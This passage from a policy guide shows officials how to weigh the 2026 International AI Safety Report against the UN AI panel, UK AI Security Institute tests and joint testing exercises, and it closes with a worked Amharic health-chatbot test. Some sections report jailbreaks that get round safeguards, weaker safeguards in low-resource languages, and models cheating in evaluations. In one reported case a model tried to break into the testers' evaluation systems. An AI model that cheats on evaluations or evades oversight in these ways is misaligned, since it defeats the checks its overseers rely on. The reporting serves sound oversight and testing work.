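Both studies predate all twelve language systems that the 2026 Report lists as examples, so an official can cite them as evidence that the problem exists, but not for how large it is now. In November 2026, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary of work by its scientific panel, still described substantial gaps in many underrepresented languages. People can also get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with few digital resources. This may worry a ministry more than a wrong answer about snacks, because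 a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in Hausa.

### Low use at home, risks from abroad

In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but Bengio and colleagues write that the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The figure appears in a list of key developments that gives no sources. Before quoting it, an official should find out where it comes from and what counted as use, since trying a chatbot once is different from using one every week. Even a small national survey would be better than relying on this figure.

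Low use of AI delays some risks, such as dependence on AI companions and trusting a model's answers too readily, because few people are exposed to them. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks may take different forms in different countries because AI use, infrastructure and institutions vary. They do not work out what this means for particular countries, and it is hard to see how they could for nearly 200.

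Other risks don't depend on local use of AI. Criminals can use it to attack a bank in a country where hardly anyone uses a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such tools. In a country with hardly any defenders, attackers have an obvious advantage. According to Global Issues, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the Barbados summit that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A minister who reads the Report's chapter on cyberattacks should therefore ask who in the country would respond to one.

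The International AI Safety Report found no effect of AI on overall employment so far. In a country with little AI use, most employers may have plenty of time to prepare. But a country that sells call-centre or writing services abroad could lose work as soon as its foreign customers adopt AI, whether or not its own companies use it.

### Models and the offices that use them

Roel Dobbe's objection that a reliable model is not necessarily a safe one matters most for decisions about public services. The objection comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, defines system safety as the management of hazards: identifying, evaluating, and eliminating or controlling them. The system includes the model, the software around it, the people who operate it, the people it affects and the organisation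 in charge.

Testing models without examining how offices use them can make the safer office look more dangerous. Suppose one office uses a model that assesses 97 out of 100 disability claims correctly. If caseworkers have two minutes for each file and their manager holds every disagreement with the model against them, they will let most of the three errors through, and claimants with no way to appeal will lose money. Another office might use a much worse model safely because a clerk checks every line of its drafts before anything goes out.

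Dobbe acknowledges that the 2025 Report mentions system safety at the start of its section on managing risk, but objects that the idea is missing from the executive summary. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that people can design safety only into whole systems, never into a model alone. Dobbe also objects that the Report does not discuss how complete its list of risks is, or how the writers chose those risks. The 2026 Report answers this only in part. Bengio gives a reason for the narrower scope, but writes only that the process involved "extensive consultation".

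The 2026 Report better addresses concerns about systems and institutions. Its chapter on risk management covers institutional as well as technical challenges, with a section on helping society absorb and recover from harm, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues also discuss automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, which involves both people and models. The team includes people who share Dobbe's approach. Shalaleh Rismani, one of the four core writers, wrote a 2024 paper on hazard analysis for AI systems with Dobbe and AJung Moon, another of the informal reviewers.

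This reply is more convincing for national policy than for a single office. The companies' safety frameworks are for developers, and strengthening infrastructure is a task for a whole country. The benefits office in the example needs to know how many minutes a caseworker should have for each file, and an international review is unlikely to settle that. A global report will always be stronger on models than on how a particular office should work, because test results for a model are useful wherever people use it, while a study of one country's benefits office may not apply to another's.

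A ministry has to do the rest of the work itself. Before buying a system, officials can write down the harms they most want to avoid, what would have to go wrong in the office for each to happen, who would notice, and who has the power to stop it. They don't need access to a frontier lab to do this, and the Report's findings on false statements and automation bias would help.

### What India and Barbados asked for

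Governments outside the main AI powers have other priorities too, although their public criticism has mostly been about global AI governance rather than the Report. Vaishnaw's foreword is friendly and praises practical methods such as model evaluations, but its title is about equitable access. Vaishnaw ties AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and "institutional readiness", and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. The 2026 Report has sections on eight kinds of risk, but none is about being left without AI. The dropped section on the research divide probably came closest to covering that risk.

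Small states made a similar case on November 23, 2026, when Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often have no chance to give their views on rules that affect them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI governance in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reports.

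Mottley also agreed that a frontier lab should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a lab's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale. The 2026 Report supports part of her argument by explaining that people may struggle to step in before an agent's failure causes harm, but it doesn't help with the contract. Mottley's officials would have to judge whether a large American company would accept such a clause from a country of fewer than 300,000 people, and which public services would stop working if someone used the switch.

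The call for testing in local languages came mainly from the UN. Guterres said the summit could help every country test whether AI systems work safely in local contexts, and he pointed to a new brief from the UN's scientific panel on the value of testing in a country's own languages. According to allAfrica, models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in African languages, Caribbean creoles and others. The 2026 Report also describes the weaker performance, but a government cannot learn from the Report whether a particular product works in Barbadian Creole.

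The summit gave governments no new right to test models. Its organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and Guterres asked countries to begin discussing a shared framework that would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation. Gill described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. Finland's transport and communications ministry came away with a broad message about governing AI well and sharing its benefits more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

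Many countries may not need frontier models for much of what they want to do. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the UN panel's view that they can "sidestep many AI risks" by building narrower systems for particular tasks or adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A ministry that takes this route should still read the 2026 Report's section on open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues find that these models are especially valuable to users with few resources, but that their safeguards are easier to remove and their developers cannot recall them after release. A ministry that runs such a model on its own computers can switch it off without asking anyone, which is part of what Mottley wanted, but it also becomes responsible for fixing the model when something goes wrong.

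### Citing the Report and deciding by it

A government can publicise the Report, or cite it in a strategy, without basing any decision on it. The Australian government's web page on the 2026 Report, for example, briefly summarises the main findings and links to the full text, but does not mention any law, budget or purchase that depended on the Report.

The page draws one conclusion of its own, that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt suitable risk management practices because AI's progress up to 2030 is uncertain. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it is too general to affect a particular choice. The page is good evidence that Australia circulates the Report, but it offers little evidence that the Report has influenced Australian policy.

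Having a nominee on the advisory panel doesn't prove that the Report influenced a government either. Chile, Ireland, Kenya, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland all have one, but their ministries may have used the Report a great deal or hardly at all. Advice to ministers often stays confidential, so the Report may have influenced a strategy that never mentions it. A government may also cite the Report in a strategy's introduction only to support a decision it had already made.

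To find out whether another government used the Report, an official can look for a specific finding cited alongside a specific choice, then check the dates, since a strategy adopted in 2025 cannot have drawn on the 2026 Report. The official can also ask whether the government would have made the same choice without the Report. If so, the Report had little influence on the decision.

In many cases the Report will be most useful when it prompts a local check. An Ethiopian ministry planning an Amharic chatbot could take the 12% figure as a warning, test current models on questions its clients ask, and launch or delay the service depending on the results. The decision would rest on the ministry's own test, but the ministry might not have run one without the Report. If officials record the edition, the finding and the date in the file, their successors can tell what the Report contributed.

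## What to read and test alongside the Report

A ministry's own test fills only one of the Report's gaps. An official can turn to the UN's new scientific panel on AI for wider coverage. The UK AI Security Institute publishes some of what it learns from testing frontier models for the British government. A network of government institutes also runs joint tests, in which a few smaller states take part. Epoch AI and METR publish newer figures than any of these bodies do.

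| | Who produces it | What access it rests on | How often it appears | Who can influence it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Report | Experts under one Chair | Published work and what companies volunteer | Yearly, plus Key Updates | Governments and companies comment, and the Chair decides | Emerging risks at the frontier |
| UN panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Published work | Yearly, plus thematic briefs | Governments appoint the members, who decide the text | Benefits and risks outside the military |
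| UK AI Security Institute | A British government body | Its own tests, some before a model's release | Irregularly, with a recurring trends report | The British government, and developers through the access they grant | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and oversight |
| Joint tests | Government institutes and offices | Tests the members run together | Three rounds from November 2024 to July 2025 | The governments taking part | Test methods, languages and AI agents |
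| A ministry's own test | Its staff | Any model open to the public | Whenever the ministry needs it | The ministry | One task in one language |

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest equivalent to the International AI Safety Report. A UN advisory body proposed it in September 2024, modelling it on the international assessments of climate change and atomic radiation, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. Each year it must synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without recommending policies, and it can issue thematic briefs in between. Its mandate does not give members access to unreleased models.

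More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them for their expertise, also taking into account discipline, gender, region and governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality. The 40 come from 37 countries. Seventeen of these countries, including Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have no nominee on the Report's panel. Eight members are African, compared with three of the Report's nominees. But members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government, so Senegal's ministries cannot pass on their comments through the Senegalese member.

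In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments to the UN's AI panel and voted against them. Its representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay also voted against, while 117 countries voted in favour and two abstained. Two Americans still sit on the panel. The vote matters more for diplomacy than for the science. The US government has now declined to back the 2026 Report and opposed the UN panel, so neither gives other countries a set of facts that Washington has accepted.

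At their first meeting, on March 3, the panel's members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The co-chairs released a preliminary report on July 1, in time for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7. All 193 UN member states could take part, and the United States sent a White House adviser. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building up countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

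The preliminary report suits those governments better than the 2026 Report does. Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) members organised it into seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, autonomy and child safety
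- governance and reliability

Three of the four subjects that the 2026 Report dropped are therefore covered again: bias, privacy and environmental impacts. The fourth, copyright, comes up only in passing.

An education ministry, for example, can read about an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those who used a tutoring system that gave hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the ordinary chatbot's users did worse than students without AI, and the tutoring system reduced this harm. A labour ministry can compare the United States, where employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, with Denmark, where researchers found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

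The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains in little depth, since they share fewer than 40 pages with an executive summary, an overview and a discussion of gaps. The panel had about three months and describes the text as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts. The report's web page offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. According to a United Nations press release (2026), a first comprehensive report should follow in 2027, for a second dialogue in New York in May. Thematic briefs arrive sooner but get less scientific scrutiny, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

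### How the panel sources its capability claims

The preliminary report draws on material from as late as June 1, 2026, a month before its release, so it is about six months more current than the 2026 Report. However, it has no new kind of evidence about frontier models, and most of its claims about what they can do trace back to a few organisations.

| Claim in the preliminary report | Source |
|---|---|
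| The best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 | Epoch AI |
| The length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months | METR |
| AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code | A blog post by Google's chief executive |
| A model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD | Anthropic |
| Firefox went from 20–30 security fixes a month to 423 in April 2026 | Mozilla, which makes Firefox |
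| AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | The 2026 Report |

Bengio and colleagues mark industry sources with an asterisk. The UN panel doesn't, so a reader has to look up each reference to find out who made a claim. In its claim about code, the panel turns a statement by one company's chief executive into one about "AI developers" in general. The Firefox figure is better supported, because Mozilla had to fix the bugs and so was in a good position to tell real ones from false alarms. But the panel wrongly describes the rise as a "1,000% surge", which would be an elevenfold increase, when 423 is at least 14 times the earlier monthly figure.

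The Report shows other signs of haste. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States, so an official should quote the chapter.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object on principle to the panel's reliance on developers. They say the panel warns that developers design most safety evaluations of their own models, then relies on evidence from developers and people close to them without explaining how it corrects for that. Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, so she does not oppose the idea of having one. The objection also applies to the 2026 Report, though less strongly because the Report marks such sources with asterisks.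 The panel would find it hard to avoid this evidence altogether, as nobody else can supply much of it, but it could label the evidence with little effort.

Tucker and colleagues also want published declarations of interest. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but the public cannot see the disclosures. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not give amounts or conditions. In February, Britain urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method.

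In a passage on health, the panel credits an AI assistant in "a national digital health application" with 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution", and names neither product. It cites a trade magazine's article about an assistant from SberHealth, which belongs to Sber, a Russian state-owned bank. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over Russia's nominee, citing links to a leading state-owned bank. The panel hasn't published who drafted which passage, so the overlap may be a coincidence, and the figure may be right. A health ministry should still find out who ran the comparison before using the figure.

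### Two panels, one chair

Bengio has less control over the UN panel's text than over the Report's. He co-chairs the panel with Ressa, and its text represents a "broad consensus" of 40 members, whereas he decides the Report's wording. The panel also has a different secretariat, coordinated by the UN's technology office, although the UN says it does not review or approve the findings. Unlike at the IPCC, governments do not approve the panel's text line by line.

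The people involved in the Report and the panel overlap somewhat. Teresa Ludermir, the panel's Brazilian member, is a senior adviser to the 2026 Report. Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, announced that several people from its community had contributed to the preliminary report. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They don't question those members' integrity, but without a published method they cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership.

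Shared evidence is a bigger problem than shared people. The panel cites the 2026 Report in at least seven places, including for the evidence dilemma and for its warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. An official who cites both documents for the Olympiad result gives a minister the same source twice. The same is true of the time horizons, since both documents rely on METR. The panel's shorter doubling time reflects newer data, not an independent measurement, so if METR has made a mistake, it affects both documents.

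Tanner and colleagues describe an expert forum whose participants saw international discussions of AI risk converging, partly because the two reports cover so many of the same issues. Some of that convergence may be repetition rather than independent agreement.

The two documents provide separate support on languages. The Report relies on BLEnD and MEGAVERSE, while the panel cites neither and uses other work. That work includes a study of medical translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An official has good reason to believe a weakness is real when different researchers find it using different tests. But agreement between the two panels on frontier capabilities adds almost nothing until someone else has run the test.

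### What the British institute finds in its own tests

The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests. By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on December 18, 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, in areas such as cyber security, chemistry and biology. It tests models before and after release and works with Britain's cyber security and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Few countries could repeat this work. The trends report came out after the 2026 Report's evidence cut-off, so it adds to the evidence there.

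Its results on safeguards are the most useful for a ministry. Testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. Better safeguards will put off a casual user, but a government should plan for a skilled and patient attacker to get through.

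techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that the institute gave only aggregated results. A ministry choosing between two suppliers therefore can't tell which one's model held out longer. The institute also partners with the companies it tests, which gives it access to models and lets it help fix weaknesses, but also gives it a reason not to embarrass the developers. It is not fully separate from the Report either, because it employs most of the Report's secretariat. Unlike a second review of the same literature, though, its test results are new evidence.

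Some of the institute's publications rest on much weaker evidence than others. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) assessed whether AI systems would become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. It drew on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis. This evidence is informed opinion, and some of the experts worked for AI developers.

One way to oversee a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The UN panel calls this promising, but adds that the written reasoning must accurately reflect how the model reached its answer and be clear enough for people to follow.

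This affects purchases as well as research. If a supplier promises to supervise an AI agent by reading its reasoning, the buyer should ask how much of its reasoning the agent writes down, and what would catch a harmful action if the agent wrote none of it down.

Even the UK AI Security Institute's own tests can mislead, because models sometimes cheat in them. The institute built a monitor to detect these attempts and treats its counts as minimums, because the monitor can miss some. In one cyber security test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A score can be too high because the model cheated or too low because the test was broken. Someone has to read the transcripts to find these problems, and readers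 who see only an aggregated figure have to trust that someone did.

### Joint tests by government institutes

A government can take part in testing without an institute on the British scale. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second and third. The other participants included Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. Kenya was the only African country among them, and the United States is not on the published lists for these two rounds. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes some participants as "government mandated offices" rather than safety institutes, which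 may encourage a country with only a small digital agency.

The first exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was a pilot. Members documented how they had tested a model, compared the effects of their different methods, and ran the model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The Network's findings concern how to run such tests, not how well the model did.

The second exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third turned to AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber security tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes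 to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records.

All three aimed to improve and align test methods, so readers should not expect them to rank products. The UN panel agrees with the Report that safeguards are weaker in languages with little digital text, and adds that these safeguards may miss local forms of abuse, such as scams in East Africa that use mobile money and local languages. A tester in Nairobi is more likely to think of such scams than one in London, which is probably the best argument for including Kenya in the testing.

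The pilot's main lesson for any ministry is that two competent teams can get different results from the same model because they set up the test differently. Before comparing its own score with a published one, a ministry needs to know the exact model version, the wording of the questions, the settings and how the testers marked the answers.

### Worked example: a health line in Amharic

Suppose Ethiopia's health ministry is considering a chatbot that answers the public's questions in Amharic. An official has read in the 2026 Report that models do worse in languages with little digital presence, a claim the Report supports with a score of 12% for Ethiopia. A team of three has to find out whether this is still true of a model the ministry could use in December 2026. One member knows what patients ask, one is a clinician who speaks Amharic, and one can write simple software.

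The team begins with a live benchmark tracker, which is free and takes an hour or two to check. Epoch AI's tracker shows how much the best models have changed since the language studies. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models answered 36% of questions correctly in 2023 and about 95% by mid-2026, according to the UN panel. That is reason enough not to quote 12% as a current figure, but it doesn't show that models have improved in Amharic, because progress in English-language science may not carry over. The tracker can also mislead because the best published score may come from a model that the ministry cannot afford, or one that has memorised answers to public tests.

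Another resource is EquATE, a language index that the panel uses for a map. It measures how many datasets and models are available for a language on the sharing platform Hugging Face. A low score is a warning sign, but a language can score high even if none of its models works well.

Next, the team reads the system card for the model it might use, which is also free and should take no more than half a day. The card can show which languages the developer tested, with what questions and on which version of the model. If Amharic is missing, the developer has published no evidence that the model meets the ministry's main requirement. If Amharic is included, the team should check where the questions came from, because a test translated from an American exam may have no questions about malaria or Ethiopian clinics. The developer also chose which results to publish, and an average over many languages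 can hide a poor result in one of them.

The third source is a government institute. The network's language exercise is relevant to whether safety rules work outside English. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released RealityTest, which tests in five languages, in text and speech, whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Both are free to read. The team should look first at which languages and models they cover. A reassuring result in French would be little evidence about Amharic, and a result from February 2025 concerns models that developers have since replaced. These publications may be most useful as templates for the team's own test. The British institute also offers its Inspect toolkit and, since June, parts of the other software it uses for evaluations.

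Running its own test will take the team far more work than the reading. The team writes 200 questions that patients really ask, with agreed answers, in both Amharic and English. The Tigrinya mistranslations suggest including names of diseases, medicines and doses. At ten minutes a question, the writing takes about 33 hours. Two people then separately mark the model's 400 answers. At two minutes an answer, this takes another 27 hours between them. The whole test takes about 60 hours, or 20 for each team member, plus whatever the developer charges for using the model. The questions should stay off the internet so that later models cannot be trained on them, and they should contain no real patient's details.

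Imagine these results:

| | Right in Amharic | Wrong in Amharic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 144 | 40 | 184 |
| Wrong in English | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The model gets 92% right in English and 75% in Amharic, a gap of 17 percentage points. To see how much of this could be chance, the team needs only the questions on which the two languages disagree. With b = 40, c = 6 and n = 200, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

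1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 0.062

The true gap is therefore probably about 11 to 23 points, if the 200 questions are typical of what patients ask. The Report's general claim still holds for this model and this task. The team cannot conclude that Amharic performance has risen from 12% to 75%, because BLEnD used questions about everyday life and averaged the scores of 16 older models. To make that comparison, the team would have to test the new model on BLEnD's own Amharic questions, and even then a high score might partly reflect memorised answers.

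For a health line, the kind of mistake matters more than the average score. Suppose the clinician finds no dangerous answers among the 200 in Amharic. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit of the true rate is then about 3 divided by the number of answers checked, or 1.5%. If the line takes 10,000 questions a month, up to 150 dangerous answers a month would still be consistent with that result. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the team would need to check 3,000 answers and find none dangerous, which is more than three people can mark in a week.

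The test also covers only the model. The UN panel recommends evaluating the whole deployed system, including its tools and users. If the chatbot translates each question into English and the answer back into Amharic, the team has to test the translation too, because the Tigrinya errors arose there. Patients will misspell words and leave out symptoms, which tidy test questions don't capture. The developer may later update the model, so the team should keep the questions and rerun them after each update.

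With results like these, the ministry could reasonably let the chatbot handle clinic addresses, opening hours and vaccination dates, and pass anything about symptoms or medicines to a nurse. It would then have someone read a sample of real conversations every week, because in the first month the public will ask questions the team didn't think of.
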